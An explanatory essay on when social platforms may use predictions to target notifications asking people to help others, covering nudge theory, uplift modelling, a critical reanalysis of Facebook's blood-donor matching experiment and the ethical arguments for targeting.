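# Personalised notifications that ask people to help others: when social platforms may target them

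## What prosocial notifications are and how platforms choose who gets them

A prosocial prompt is a message that asks someone to do something mainly to benefit others, such as giving blood, donating money, voting or getting vaccinated. Charities and health services have long sent such appeals, and social platforms now send them too, usually as phone notifications. A platform also has a record of what each person has clicked on, ignored and done before. It can use that record to predict who is likely to respond, and then decide whom to ask, about what and when.

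The simplest prompts go to everyone. In July 2026 the Red Cross declared a national blood shortage emergency in the United States and urged healthy people of all blood types to donate as soon as possible, as WGAU's *Red Cross declares national blood shortage emergency* (2026) reported. Facebook's blood donation tool is more selective, and sends notifications about nearby opportunities to people who have signed up. BNet, a system described in *CBRS* (2026), finds requests for blood in social media group messages and alerts possible donors. *Ethics of digital, data-based nudges* (Luger-Bazinger, Marquez and colleagues, 2022) describes a non-medical example, an app from the European research project DyMoN whose notifications encourage people to walk or cycle instead of driving. The designers adapt each message to the user's location, the weather, the traffic and the nearby cycle paths, partly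 because a message that fits the situation needs less data about the person.

It isn't always clear whether a notification is prosocial. A vaccination reminder is a borderline case, because vaccination protects the person who gets it as well as the people around them. Reminders to students to renew their own financial aid fall outside the category, although some of the best research on choosing whom to remind comes from that setting.

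### Prompts as nudges

Most prosocial prompts are nudges, which are changes to how a choice appears that are meant to alter behaviour without removing options or changing their price much. The term comes from *Nudge*, a 2008 book by the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. In *Misconceptions about nudges*, Sunstein (2018) counts reminders and warnings as nudges but excludes subsidies, taxes and fines because they impose "significant material incentives". A notification that the local blood bank is running short is therefore a nudge, but it would stop being one if it offered $100 for a donation. Thaler and Sunstein also require that a nudge be easy and cheap to avoid. A single notification meets this requirement because anyone can swipe it away in a second, but it is less clear whether the thirtieth does.

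A prompt can meet this definition regardless of who benefits. In *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein defended nudging as a way to make people better off "as judged by themselves", and one of Sunstein's recurring examples is a GPS device, which helps drivers reach a place they have already chosen. A blood donor gives up an hour and some blood, and a stranger benefits. The usual defence therefore covers a prosocial prompt only when the recipient already wanted to help and needed a reminder. For other recipients, supporters have to justify the prompt by its benefit to others.

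### What a platform can vary

A sender with a uniform policy uses no personal data. It sends every eligible person the same prompt or picks recipients at random. A sender with a targeting rule uses data about a person to decide whether or when to prompt them, what to prompt them about, or how to word the prompt.

Platforms decide separately who gets a notification, what it is about, when to send it and how to word it. A blood service, for example, might first decide whether a woman who gave blood six weeks ago should hear from it at all this month. If so, it has to choose between telling her about the hospital across town and Friday's blood drive at her workplace. It can send the message on Monday morning or Thursday evening, and it can stress the shortage or thank her for her last donation. Agrawal (2026), in *LLM-Based Intelligent Notification Composition*, reviewed 28 academic and industrial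 sources on commercial notifications and concluded that companies have worked hard on audience, content and timing, but much less on wording.

Instagram chooses notifications in several steps, according to Meta's public description, *Instagram Notifications AI system*. The system first looks for the best moment to send anything that is not urgent. It then collects the notifications it could send, scores each one on factors including how well it matches what the person tends to interact with, filters them, and ranks the rest by expected engagement. Meta's *A new ranking framework for better notification quality on Instagram* (2025) explains that the models are trained on the probability of a click and on measures such as time spent, and that a newer layer lowers the score of any candidate that closely resembles what the person has recently received. These training targets are commercial, so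 a platform that wanted blood donations could reuse most of this system but would have to replace clicks with some record of people actually helping.

In practice, deciding whether to send a notification is hard to separate from deciding when to send it. *A Self-Triggered Agentic Push Recommendation System* (2026) describes two common designs. In one, the platform plans in advance how many notifications each user should get and when. In the other, it checks at fixed intervals whether it is a good moment to send one. Advance plans become outdated, while very frequent checks use a lot of computing power.

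Platforms used to write notifications by filling a name or a product into a template. Many still do, but language models are changing this quickly. *PushGen* (Bie, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, in which a language model drafts notifications in a specified style and a second model ranks the drafts and selects one. That system serves hundreds of millions of people a day. *PushDualGen* (2026) presents a later Kuaishou system in which a language model picks the video for each person and then, in some cases, writes the text that explains the pick.

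Agrawal keeps the decisions apart because companies often credit the text with gains that came from better targeting or timing. A charity that changed its mailing list and its message in the same week, for example, would not know which change had worked. The delivery company DoorDash avoided this problem in one test by changing only the framing and keeping the user, the item and the timing the same. Engagement rose by 1.8% over messages from personalised templates.

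In *Personalized nudging*, the behavioural economist Stuart Mills (2020) instead separates choice personalisation, which varies the outcome that a nudge steers people toward, from delivery personalisation, which varies the method of steering. His Behavioral Scientist article, *The Future of Nudging Will Be Personal*, gives an example of each. If a pension contribution of 6% of salary is too much for John and too little for Susan, an employer using choice personalisation might steer John toward 4% and Susan toward 8%. Delivery personalisation might steer two people toward the same goal by setting a default for Sasha, who procrastinates, and telling Rory what most people do, because Rory cares what other people think.

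Asking one person for blood and another for money is choice personalisation, as is directing two donors to different hospitals. The sender personalises delivery if every message asks for blood at the same hospital, but one mentions the neighbours who gave last month and another mentions the shortage. Deciding whether to prompt someone at all does not fit well under either heading, though Mills notes that not nudging is always an option. When a platform continually adjusts its nudges to each person's reactions, the legal scholar Karen Yeung calls this a hypernudge.

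Mills (2020), in the doctoral thesis *A Theory of Personalised Nudging*, ties choice personalisation to the "best outcome" for a person and delivery personalisation to the "most effective" method. Both definitions raise concerns when the benefit goes to somebody else. The best pension is plainly the one that is best for the saver, but the hospital that most needs a blood donor may be an hour's drive from the donor's home, and somebody has to decide whose interest counts. Choice personalisation thus gives the platform a say in which needs each person hears about. Delivery personalisation raises a different worry, that the sender has studied what a person finds hard to refuse.

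### Response, baseline and uplift

Many of the people most likely to act would do so without a prompt, so targeting them is less useful than it seems when a platform is not going to prompt everyone.

The response probability is the predicted chance that a person acts after receiving a prompt. The baseline probability is the predicted chance that the same person acts without one. Uplift is the response probability minus the baseline probability, or in other words the change that the prompt itself causes. In the notation of Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, who studied financial-aid reminders to more than 53,000 students:

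uplift(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

Here Y(1) is what a person does if prompted, and Y(0) is what the same person does if left alone. Each equals 1 if the person acts and 0 if not. X is what the platform knows about people, and x is one profile, such as women in their thirties who gave blood last year and live within 3 km of a hospital. E is the average over everyone who fits the profile.

Nobody can observe Y(1) − Y(0) for a single person. If a platform prompts a man on Tuesday to give blood, it can see whether he does, but not what he would have done without the message. Leaving him alone next month would not show this either, because his circumstances will have changed and he will already have had one prompt. *Uplift Regression* (2019) credits the formal framework to the statistician Donald Rubin, in 1974, and cites Paul Holland's 1986 work for this problem, which the field calls the fundamental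 problem of causal inference.

A platform can estimate uplift by choosing at random who gets the prompt, then comparing those who got it with those who did not. Among people with the same profile, the two groups differ only by chance and by the prompt, so the gap between their rates of acting estimates the uplift for that profile. *Learning to rank for uplift modeling* (Devriendt, Guns and Verbeke, 2020) describes one simple method, which trains one predictive model on the people who got the message and another on the people who did not. The platform runs each new person through both models, subtracts one prediction from the other, and ranks people by the difference. However, the sender must withhold the prompt from some people who might have acted on it, and the estimates can be very noisy because each is a small difference between two uncertain predictions.

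Instagram made this switch for its daily digest, a notification that lists new stories. Meta (2022) reported that filtering the digest by predicted clicks had raised the click rate, but that a large share of the notifications went to active users, many of whom would have seen the stories anyway. Its engineers therefore randomly dropped each eligible notification with a probability of 50%, trained an uplift model on the results, and then sent only the notifications with a high predicted effect. Meta sent substantially fewer notifications and saw no decline in engagement. *Incremental Recommendation via Causal Models* (2026) applies the same idea on a live system with tens of millions of users. By contrast, *Matching Algorithms for Blood Donation* (McElfresh, Kroer and colleagues, 2021) describes a Facebook model that predicted a response probability, the chance that a donor would act once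 notified.

The two rankings can differ widely. In an invented example, Ana, Ben and Chen are all eligible to give blood, and we assume the platform knows their true probabilities.

| Person | Baseline probability | Response probability | Uplift (percentage points) | Rank by response | Rank by uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60% | 62% | +2 | 1 | 2 |
| Ben | 5% | 15% | +10 | 3 | 1 |
| Chen | 30% | 28% | −2 | 2 | 3 |

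A platform with one prompt to send picks Ana if it ranks people by response and Ben if it ranks them by uplift. Ana was probably going to give blood anyway. Ben most likely still won't, but the prompt raises his chance of donating by five times as much as it raises Ana's. Prompting Chen makes a donation slightly less likely.

The gap is easier to see with 100 people of each type. If the platform sends no prompts, 95 of the 300 people give blood. If it prompts everyone, 105 do, but it can get the same result with a third of the messages by prompting only the people like Ben. If it instead has 200 prompts and ranks people by response, it prompts those like Ana and those like Chen. The extra donations from people like Ana are cancelled by the donations lost from people like Chen, so the total stays at 95. The platform's own figures would still look good, because 90 of the 200 people prompted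 gave blood. That is a rate of 45%, compared with 15% if it had prompted only the people like Ben.

*Fairness Evaluation for Uplift Modeling in the Absence of Ground Truth* (2024) lists marketers' names for the four types of people involved. Sure things act whether or not they get a message, and lost causes don't act either way. Persuadables act only if they get a message, and do-not-disturbs act only if they don't get one. Ana is close to a sure thing. People like Ben are mostly lost causes, with some persuadables. People like Chen must include a few do-not-disturbs, perhaps people who meant to give and resent the reminder.

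A common shortcut is to prompt the people with the lowest baseline, on the theory that they need prompting most. Here the shortcut would also choose Ben, but only by luck. If there were somebody with a 1% chance of giving blood whether prompted or not, it would choose that person before Ben, and the message would be wasted. Athey and her co-authors make the general point that a low baseline is not in itself a reason to expect a large effect.

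### The question in dispute

Even if a platform could estimate uplift perfectly, people would still disagree about whether, and on what conditions, it may use predictions about its users to decide whom to ask for help. Supporters argue that targeting brings more help to the people who need it while interrupting fewer potential helpers. Some critics respond that fitting a prompt to a person's habits and weak spots is manipulative, however good the cause. Others would allow targeting only of people who have agreed to it beforehand. Still others object mainly to the platform's role, because they think a private platform has no standing to choose which causes its users hear about.

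## How Facebook matched blood donors with nearby requests

Facebook's blood donation tool is one of the few cases where researchers have published how a platform chose prompts to help others and what happened when it changed the method. In late 2019 Facebook ran an experiment that varied only which nearby hospital or blood bank each donor heard about. McElfresh and colleagues, a team from Facebook, the University of Maryland and Columbia University, described it in a 2021 preprint and a 2023 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Both give the same main result, that the share of notifications that led a donor to act rose from 3.7% to 3.9%. That rise is statistically significant on its own, but a comparison group in the same experiment makes it look less certain.

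### The tool

According to *Made in Menlo Park* (Noon, 2020), published on Facebook's website, the company launched the tool in India in 2017 after engineers noticed that people there kept posting appeals for blood. Many Indian hospitals rely on replacement donation, in which a patient's friends and relatives give blood to replace what the patient uses. A patient may need to find five such donors before an operation. Facebook wanted to supply blood banks with regular volunteers instead.

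When Facebook brought the tool to Bangladesh, it planned to let both individuals and hospitals post requests, and to pass these on to nearby donors. By 2020, only registered blood banks could post them. Sign-ups had reached 11 million by June 2018 (Budaraju, 2018, *Making it Easier to Donate Blood*). Three years later, they had passed 100 million and the tool had reached 37 countries (Jin, 2021, *Over 100 Million People Have Signed Up for Local Blood Donation Notifications*). The New Zealand Blood Service joined in December 2021, which appears to be the most recent expansion.

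It is unclear whether the tool still runs in 2026. Meta's *Empowering people to support each other*, an undated page about the company's charitable tools, lists fundraisers, crisis response and voting but not blood donation. This is weak evidence that the tool has closed, since the page may list only some of the company's tools.

Users signed up through their Facebook profile. When a notification arrived, they could call the blood bank or set a reminder. The technology journalist Grigonis reported at the launch that the American version did not appear to ask for a blood type. Noon describes an alert in Hyderabad for a boy who needed A-negative blood. One user replied apologetically that his blood was A-positive, and the blood bank told him he could still donate for other patients.

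Everyone who received these notifications had therefore asked for them, although agreeing to alerts may not mean agreeing to predictions about oneself. Facebook was also making such predictions outside the experiment. According to Noon, its engineers had built machine learning systems that used people's past behaviour, both on the tool and on Facebook generally, to adjust how many people each request reached and how often. They wanted more donors without overwhelming the blood banks or wearing people out.

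### Predicting who would act

Facebook cannot see whether somebody gives blood at a hospital, so McElfresh and colleagues counted meaningful actions, such as creating a reminder to donate or calling a blood bank. They could only count actions that people took within Facebook, so the measure may miss a donor who reads the notification and goes straight to the blood bank. It also counts a reminder as a success even if the person then ignores it.

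The team considers meaningful action a reliable indicator of donation, but its evidence is weak. It cites a survey at partner blood banks in India and Brazil in which 20% of people said Facebook influenced their decision to donate (also reported in Budaraju, 2019, *Helping Increase Blood Donations in the US*). Because the survey covered people who were already at a blood bank, it cannot show how many of the people who set a reminder went to one.

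Between 3% and 4% of the hundreds of millions of notifications in one month of data led to a meaningful action. Donors who used Facebook every day were about 43% more likely to act on a notification than those who used it about once a week. Requests less than 3 km away were 20% more likely to get a response than those further away, and donors who had received no notifications for 60 days were 12% more likely to act than those notified more recently. These are correlations, and daily users may act more often because they see more of their notifications.

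The researchers then trained a model to predict how likely each possible notification was to get a response. The model used 120 gradient boosted decision trees, which are small flowcharts of yes-or-no questions, each built to correct the errors left by those before it. The most important input was whether the donor had recently taken a meaningful action, with 18% of the total importance. Next came the donor's age (8.5%), city (7.5%) and number of Facebook friends (7.3%), and the distance between donor and hospital (6.8%).

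The model had an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.66. This means that if we pick one notification at random from those that led to action and another from those that did not, the model gives the first a higher score 66% of the time. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking would give 1, so the model is better than chance but makes many mistakes. Most of its predictions fell between 0% and 10%, and the average prediction was 3.43%.

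Even 0.66 may overstate how well the model could choose between hospitals for the same donor, which is what Facebook used it for in the experiment. The figure covers notifications to all kinds of donors, so much of it probably reflects the model's ability to tell active donors from inactive ones. A donor's age, city, friends and recent activity are the same whichever hospital she hears about, so only distance changes among the five most important inputs.

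### Sharing donors between hospitals

McElfresh and colleagues treat this as a problem of matching donors with recipients, meaning hospitals, blood banks and blood drives. They link each donor to every recipient the donor could give to, and weight each link by the model's response probability. Each donor can receive at most one notification a day, but any number of donors can be notified about the same recipient. The team also limits how often it notifies each donor, to respect people's time and because donors must typically wait eight weeks or more between donations.

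The simplest targeting rule, Max, notifies each donor about the available recipient with the highest weight. Because the model doesn't limit how many donors a hospital can take, these choices also maximise the total weight. The baseline, Rand, picks one of the donor's available recipients at random. It uses the donor's location but no prediction about their behaviour, so it is close to a uniform policy. It also resembled how the tool already worked.

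Max can leave some recipients with too few donors. If people are slightly more likely to respond to a request from a city-centre hospital than from a rural one, Max notifies everyone within reach of both about the city-centre request. McElfresh and colleagues worry that this would hurt rural hospitals and small centres with little web presence, which probably struggle to recruit donors already. Those hospitals might then leave the platform, which would be worse for donors too.

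To measure this, the team compares what each recipient gets with what it would get under Rand. Let Y(v) be the sum of the response probabilities over all the notifications about recipient v, which is the number of actions the model expects. Let m(v) be the average of the same sum under Rand. A set of notifications is γ-proportional if, for every pair of recipients v and w:

γ × Y(w)/m(w) ≤ Y(v)/m(v)

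A γ of 1 gives every recipient the same multiple of its Rand amount, while a γ of 0 allows a recipient to get nothing. Finding notifications that exactly meet a given γ above zero is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast on all large cases, even if a planner knew in advance which recipients would be available each day. The researchers therefore aim for proportionality on average.

One compromise, RandMax, mixes the two policies by using Rand for each donor with probability γ and Max with probability 1 − γ. In an invented example with γ = 0.3, 1,000 donors live near both a central and a rural hospital. Each donor has a 4% chance of acting on a notification about the central hospital and a 2% chance of acting on one about the rural hospital.

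| Policy | Notifications, central | Notifications, rural | Expected actions, central | Expected actions, rural | Total actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 1,000 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Rand | 500 | 500 | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| RandMax, γ = 0.3 | 850 | 150 | 34 | 3 | 37 |

McElfresh and colleagues state that RandMax always achieves at least a share 1 − γ of the best possible total, which is 70% here. This is right, because on average 70% of donors get the best choice and the rest can only add to the total. In the example, the mixture achieves 37 of 40 actions, or 92.5%.

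They also state that RandMax guarantees proportionality of γ, here 0.3, but this claim is too strong by their own definition. The rural hospital gets 3 actions, 30% of what it would get under Rand, while the central hospital gets 34, or 170%. The definition compares hospitals with each other, so the proportionality is 0.3 ÷ 1.7, or about 0.18. To reach 0.3 in this example, the platform would have to set γ at about 0.46, which lowers the total to about 35 actions. RandMax guarantees only that each hospital gets, on average, at least a share γ of what it would have got under Rand. That is still useful to a rural hospital, but it doesn't limit how far ahead the central one can get.

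Treating Rand as fair is a choice. Under Rand, a hospital in a crowded district hears from more donors because more of them live nearby, whether or not it is short of blood. The weights don't measure need, so a blood bank with a day's supply left counts the same as one with full refrigerators. McElfresh and colleagues acknowledge that their scores are only one option and say the people affected should decide what fairness means.

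### Simulations in 12 cities

The researchers first tested the policies in simulations using Facebook's data from 12 large cities. Each city had roughly 1,000 donors and 100 recipients, and a donor could be notified about any recipient within 15 km. Every donor received one notification every 14 days for 60 days, four in all, so an average recipient would have been the subject of about 40.

In most cities Max left at least one recipient with none. McElfresh and colleagues name two exceptions in their results section, which makes 10 cities out of 12, but give the number as 11 in their discussion. The gain in return was modest. Rand achieved at least 90% of Max's total in every city and more than 95% in five of them. The team summarises Max's advantage as 5–10% more expected donations.

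That advantage depends on the model's accuracy. The simulations scored each policy by adding up the model's predicted probabilities, and Max always picks the highest of them. If the predictions contain errors, as an AUC of 0.66 suggests, Max will tend to pick recipients whose predicted probabilities are too high, and the real gain will be smaller than the simulated one.

The researchers tested a more elaborate compromise than RandMax, called AdaptMatch, but did not report simulations of RandMax itself. AdaptMatch computes a plan that maximises the total while keeping a chosen level of proportionality. If a donor's planned recipient is unavailable that day, the policy picks Rand or Max at random. In three of the cities, some settings of AdaptMatch beat Rand's total while staying almost perfectly proportional. This suggests that a platform could get part of the benefit of maximising the total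 without excluding anyone.

Results from simulated data were more extreme. The team placed donors and recipients on maps of Jakarta, Istanbul, São Paulo and San Francisco according to where people live, and made up the response rates. The total under Rand was only 60–80% of the total under Max. In San Francisco, some recipients got four times as much under Max as under Rand, and most of the others got almost nothing. Both the platform's gain from choosing the recipient and the resulting inequality seem to depend heavily on how much recipients differ in their appeal to donors.

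### The 2019 experiment

Facebook compared Max with Rand on real donors from November 23 to December 17, 2019. It randomly assigned each donor to one of the two policies and sent them one notification every 14 days. Only permanent recipients such as hospitals and large blood banks took part, so the results do not cover blood drives or emergency appeals. McElfresh and colleagues report that 1,359,980 donors received notifications, but their results table contains only 1,263,002 notifications. These figures are inconsistent if each of those donors received at least one notification.

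About a third of the notifications went to donors with only one possible recipient. For these people the two policies are identical, so any difference between them must come from chance or from some flaw in the comparison. The counts in the published table give these rates:

| Donor's options | Rand: actions / notifications | Rand: rate | Max: actions / notifications | Max: rate | Gap (percentage points) |
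|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two or more recipients | 15,551 / 420,230 | 3.70% | 16,054 / 412,387 | 3.89% | 0.19 |
| One recipient | 10,534 / 215,544 | 4.89% | 10,755 / 214,841 | 5.01% | 0.12 |

McElfresh and colleagues report action rates of 4.7% and 4.8% for donors with one recipient, but these figures do not match their own counts. They base their conclusion on donors with two or more recipients, whose action rate was a relative 5% or so higher under Max.

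Dividing each gap in the table by its standard error gives a z-score. By convention, a gap is significant if its z-score is above 1.96, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce it. The z-score for donors with two or more recipients is about 4.6, which agrees with the team's finding. But donors with one recipient also acted more often in the Max group, with a z-score of about 1.8. If there were no real difference between the groups, a gap at least that large would arise about 7% of the time.

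If whatever raised the rate among donors with one recipient also raised it among the others, only the excess is due to Max:

(3.893 − 3.701) − (5.006 − 4.887) ≈ 0.07 percentage points

This excess is well short of statistical significance, with a z-score of about 0.9 and a 95% confidence interval from about −0.08 to +0.23 points. Comparing the relative increases (5.2% and 2.4%) instead gives a z-score of about 1.5. These calculations treat every notification as independent, but some donors received two, so the true uncertainty is probably slightly larger.

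Max still probably helped a little, perhaps by 2–5%, but the evidence is weaker than the headline comparison suggests. Facebook assigned donors at random, which is normally enough to justify the main comparison, and subtracting a noisy second gap makes any result less certain. The gap among donors with one recipient may well be luck, but it was a built-in check on the experiment, and it came close to indicating a problem.

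The projected benefits are also uncertain. McElfresh and colleagues multiply the rise by the 85 million people registered with the tool at the time. Their discussion gives the result as 170,000 more people taking action, a footnote gives 160,000, and the abstract gives about 100,000. Max can only help donors who have a choice of recipients, and those donors received about two-thirds of the notifications in the experiment. Adjusting for that share gives about 108,000, and using only the excess over the comparison group gives about 41,000.

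The experiment compared one notification with another and had no group that received none, so it could not measure uplift. Both policies notified everyone on the same schedule, so it also did not test whom to notify or when. The researchers did not measure actual donations or how evenly the real notifications were spread between hospitals. In an earlier short version of the paper, McElfresh and colleagues wrote that equitable treatment of recipients needed more work before Facebook deployed the system at large scale.

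### Evidence on actual donations

Better evidence that the tool led people to give blood comes from its American launch. In *Promoting blood donation through social media*, Harrell, Simons and Clasen (2022) used records from 363 collection facilities in 46 states and Washington, D.C., between March and September 2019. Facebook introduced the tool at different times in different places, so they could compare facilities that had it with those that did not yet have it. They estimate that the tool caused 0.55 extra donations per facility per day, an increase of 4.0% (95% confidence interval 0.04% to 8.0%). Donations from first-time donors rose by 0.15 per facility per day, or 18.9% (interval 4.7% to 33.1%).

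When announcing the tool's success, Jin cited the 19% figure for first-time donors but not the 4% figure for all donors. The estimates imply that first-time donors accounted for only about 6% of donations, and that most of the extra blood came from people who had given before. The 4% figure matters more to a hospital that needs blood this week, although new donors may be worth more over several years.

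The study's design was good but not a clean randomised trial. A computer set the order of the rollout by state. However, when registering the study, Harrell (2021) disclosed in *Addressing Public Health Needs by Promoting Prosocial Behaviors Through Social Media* that Facebook had launched in some cities first to check the product and help its partnerships with blood banks. The study was registered almost two years after it ended, so registration could not commit the researchers to an analysis before they saw the data. The interval for all donations almost included zero, so small choices in the analysis could matter.

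Jin also reported that the share of donors in Brazil and India who said a Facebook notification had influenced them rose from 0% to 14% in a year. Harrell and colleagues counted only donors who had received a message from the tool, so the figure had to start at zero. It also doesn't measure how many additional people donated because of the notifications, since someone influenced by a reminder may have been planning to donate anyway.

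Blood banks' own figures vary widely. A Facebook drive accounted for 68% of voluntary walk-in donors at one Mumbai blood bank, according to Noon. The American Red Cross reported in 2019, in *New Facebook Feature Schedules Hundreds of Blood Donations*, that more than a million people had signed up and that the tool had helped to schedule just over 600 Red Cross appointments. Some people will have gone to other blood banks or booked in other ways, but clearly many who sign up for notifications don't go on to give blood. None of these figures comes with a comparison group.

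*Boosting Blood Donations Through Facebook Engagement* (Ramondt, Kerkhof and Merz, 2025) reports a Dutch trial of 1,891 people who had just registered as blood donors. The researchers asked a randomly chosen group to follow the national blood bank's Facebook page, which carried about four posts a week on topics such as patients' stories and how the blood bank works. The blood bank wrote these posts for all its followers, so the trial did not test personalised notifications. But it used the blood bank's records of real donations over a year, and the matching experiment had no such records.

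Of those who followed the page, 57.8% made a first donation, compared with 51.4% of those who did not, so followers were about 12% more likely to make one. The researchers describe followers as 32% more likely to do so, but 32% is the increase in the odds. Followers also made 17% more donations in total, although their attitudes to donating and to the blood bank did not improve.

The result is hard to trust because the researchers removed many people after assigning them to groups. They dropped 155 of the 548 people they had asked to follow the page because those people declined, and 140 of the 636 in the control group because those people had started following it on their own. This probably removed some of the less committed donors from the first group and some of the more committed donors from the control group. Both removals would make the page look more effective than it was. If, for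 illustration, 42% of those who declined and 58% of those who followed unprompted went on to make a first donation, putting everyone back would shrink the difference from 6.4 percentage points to less than half a point.

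## The case for using predictions to prompt people to help

Supporters of targeting can put their case in five steps:

1. The help matters a great deal to the people who receive it.
2. A prompt costs the person who gets it very little, and that person can ignore it.
3. People differ in how they respond to prompts.
4. A platform that can predict these differences can therefore bring about more help with the same number of prompts, or as much help with fewer.
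5. A platform has to put its notifications in some order anyway, so it can't stay neutral by refusing to predict.

Supporters conclude that a platform with good predictions should use them to prompt people to help. Each step of their argument has able defenders, but most of those defenders were writing about other subjects, such as global poverty, government policy or pensions. Their arguments don't all carry over to blood donation, mainly because donating is a burden on the donor and benefits someone else.

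### Large benefits and small costs

In 1972, the philosopher Peter Singer gave the best-known argument for the first step. If you walk past a shallow pond where a child is drowning, you ought to wade in and save the child, even if it ruins your clothes. Singer thinks the same applies to strangers far away. In an essay on BBVA OpenMind, he argues that most people in industrialised countries could reduce extreme poverty without giving up anything of comparable moral significance, because they have money left after paying for necessities.

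Singer's argument fits blood donation better than it fits most charity. A healthy donor loses an hour and some blood that the body replaces, while a patient without blood may die. But critics of Singer point out that his argument has no obvious stopping point, since there is always another person who could easily be rescued. Few people walk past a second child drowning in a pond, but a notification system can send requests that are easy to meet indefinitely. Singer's example also has only one passer-by, whereas many people could usually answer a given request for blood.

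These differences affect how strong the duty is. Von Oldenburg-Ruehle, Engelen and Archer (2021) distinguish perfect duties, imperfect duties and supererogatory acts. A perfect duty applies on every occasion, like the duty not to steal. An imperfect duty, such as the duty to help others, leaves people some choice about when and how to fulfil it. Supererogatory acts are good but go beyond duty. *Nudging Charitable Giving* argues that a charity may nudge people toward perfect duties even if this reduces their autonomy somewhat, and that nudging can be the best available strategy for imperfect ones. Giving blood at one particular hospital on Friday is at most a way of fulfilling an imperfect duty, so the argument for accepting some loss of autonomy doesn't cover it.

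Supporters can defend these prompts without claiming that people have a duty to help. We ask friends to help us move house without thinking they owe it to us. If the help is valuable and the request is harmless, that may be enough to justify asking.

The second step is the claim that the request is close to harmless. In *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction*, Sunstein (2016) warns against judging all nudges together, because a fair objection to default rules may not apply to reminders. A default can work through inattention because it takes effect when a person does nothing, whereas someone who ignores a reminder to give blood has not given any. This is a good defence of a single prompt, but a weaker one of a system that will send prompts for years, because the burden of interruption adds up.

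### Differences between people

Mills bases his case for personalised nudges on what he calls the problem of heterogeneity, which is that the same nudge can lead different people to do different things. Mills writes in Behavioral Scientist that Sunstein argued in 2012 that designers need to know who differs from whom, and in what way. That takes data. Sunstein has written about personalised defaults, which give each person the option that seems to suit them. Sunstein also thinks designers should collect only data they can expect to be relevant. A blood service would have good reason to use the date of someone's last donation, but much less reason to use their number of Facebook friends, even though that number was one of the most important inputs to Facebook's model.

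A study of New York City parking tickets suggests that a uniform policy can waste effort. *When a Nudge Can Hurt the Disadvantaged*, an article from the Smith School of Business, reports that the wording of the reminder letters hardly mattered and that most of the effort went to people who would have paid anyway. The article concludes that targeting people on their past behaviour looks both more efficient and fairer. The efficiency claim seems right, but the people who pay most of the late fees were also the least likely to respond. Sending them the letters instead helps only if the letters change what they do, and a low payment rate doesn't show that.

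*Nudges that hurt those already hurting* (Thunström, Gilbert and Jones Ritten, 2018) provides the clearest evidence that a uniform nudge can harm some people. Its laboratory experiment tested a reminder that money spent now is not available for other things, which was meant to curb spending by making its cost more noticeable. The paper distinguishes three kinds of people by how much it hurts them to pay. Spendthrifts feel too little of this pain and spend more than they would like, tightwads feel too much and spend less than they would like, and unconflicted consumers are content with what they spend.

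The reminder did not affect the spendthrifts, who could have benefited from it, but it reduced spending among the tightwads, who were already spending too little. Mills's article says that the spendthrifts also spent less, but Thunström writes in a later summary that the reminder entirely failed to affect them. Thunström's version is correct, and it is a stronger argument against uniform nudges. Someone who looked only at average spending would see it fall and might call the reminder a success, even though the whole drop came from people it made worse off.

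Supporters of personalisation cite this study, and it does show why a designer might want to treat people differently, but it also shows a danger in targeting. If a platform trained an uplift model on this experiment to reduce spending, the model would rank the tightwads first because only they reacted. The platform would then send the reminder to the people it hurt. Prosocial prompts could have the same problem. The people who respond most readily to appeals may include some who already give more money than they can afford, or who donate blood when they are run down because they find it hard to say no.

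So step 4 needs a better target than uplift. One simple version is:

net benefit(x) = uplift(x) × (b − c(x)) − i(x)

Here b is the value of a donation to the patient, c(x) is the burden of donating for a person with profile x, and i(x) is the burden of the interruption, which falls on everyone who gets the prompt. Suppose, in arbitrary units, that b is 100 and i is 1. Ben, from the earlier example, has an uplift of 10 percentage points. If his burden from donating is 10, prompting him is worth 0.10 × 90 − 1 = 8. Another donor has an uplift of 12 points but often feels ill after donating, so her burden is 60. Prompting her is worth only 0.12 × 40 − 1 = 3.8. A platform that ranked people by uplift would choose her first. It can estimate uplift from an experiment, but it can learn very little about c(x) from clicks and donations.

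### Whether a platform can be neutral

The fifth step is a reply to people who would prefer that platforms didn't influence anyone. Sunstein argues that choice architecture, the setting in which people choose, is unavoidable. Any shop has to display some products first, and any website has a design that affects what people pick. He notes that television viewers are more likely to choose channel 2 or 3 than channel 150, even though switching takes almost no effort.

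A platform affects giving even if it has no targeting rule. Instagram already ranks notifications by expected engagement. If it ranked blood requests the same way, they would compete with friends' photos, and if it left them out, fewer people would hear about them. Either choice would affect how much blood a hospital gets.

However, the argument from inevitability proves less than its supporters sometimes suggest. A cafeteria has to put the food somewhere, but a platform doesn't have to send prompts. Even though it must order the notifications it sends, it can leave prompts out or pick their recipients at random. Sunstein says that designers can aim for some kinds of neutrality, for example between religions or political views. Inevitability therefore removes one objection to targeting, but the reason to prefer targeting to a lottery has to come from the extra help it produces.

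### "As judged by themselves"

The usual defence of nudging is that it makes people better off by their own standards. In *As Judged by Themselves* (2016), Sunstein applies this standard only to decisions that affect nobody but the chooser, and notes that many other nudges aim to reduce harm to others. Blood donation affects other people, so it falls outside the first group, but it doesn't fit naturally in the second either, because someone who doesn't donate hasn't harmed anybody.

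Some prosocial prompts do meet the standard. Sunstein (2017), in *'Better Off, as Judged by Themselves'*, separates three situations:

- The person already has a clear preference, and the nudge makes it easier to act on.
- The person has a self-control problem, and the nudge helps to overcome it.
- The person would be content with either outcome, or comes to prefer one of them because of the nudge.

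Someone who wants to give blood but keeps forgetting is in the first situation, and someone who keeps putting it off until next month is in the second. Many donors may be in one of these situations. The philosophers Bart Engelen and Thomas Nys argue that nudges can help people act on their moral intentions (cited in Ivanković and Kudlek, 2025, *Nudges, norms and moral progress*). Everyone who received Facebook's blood donation notifications had signed up for them, which is some evidence that they were willing to donate.

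A case is harder to judge when someone had no wish to give, gave after a prompt, and was glad afterwards. In *Behavioural public policies and charitable giving*, Bovens (2018) asks whether people who respond to charity nudges are acting on preferences they had before giving or ones they formed afterwards, and whether this matters for their autonomy. I think it matters a lot here, since people often adjust their beliefs to fit what they have done. If the prompt produced the gladness, the gladness can't show that the prompt served what the person wanted, because a different prompt might have left the same person equally glad not to have given.

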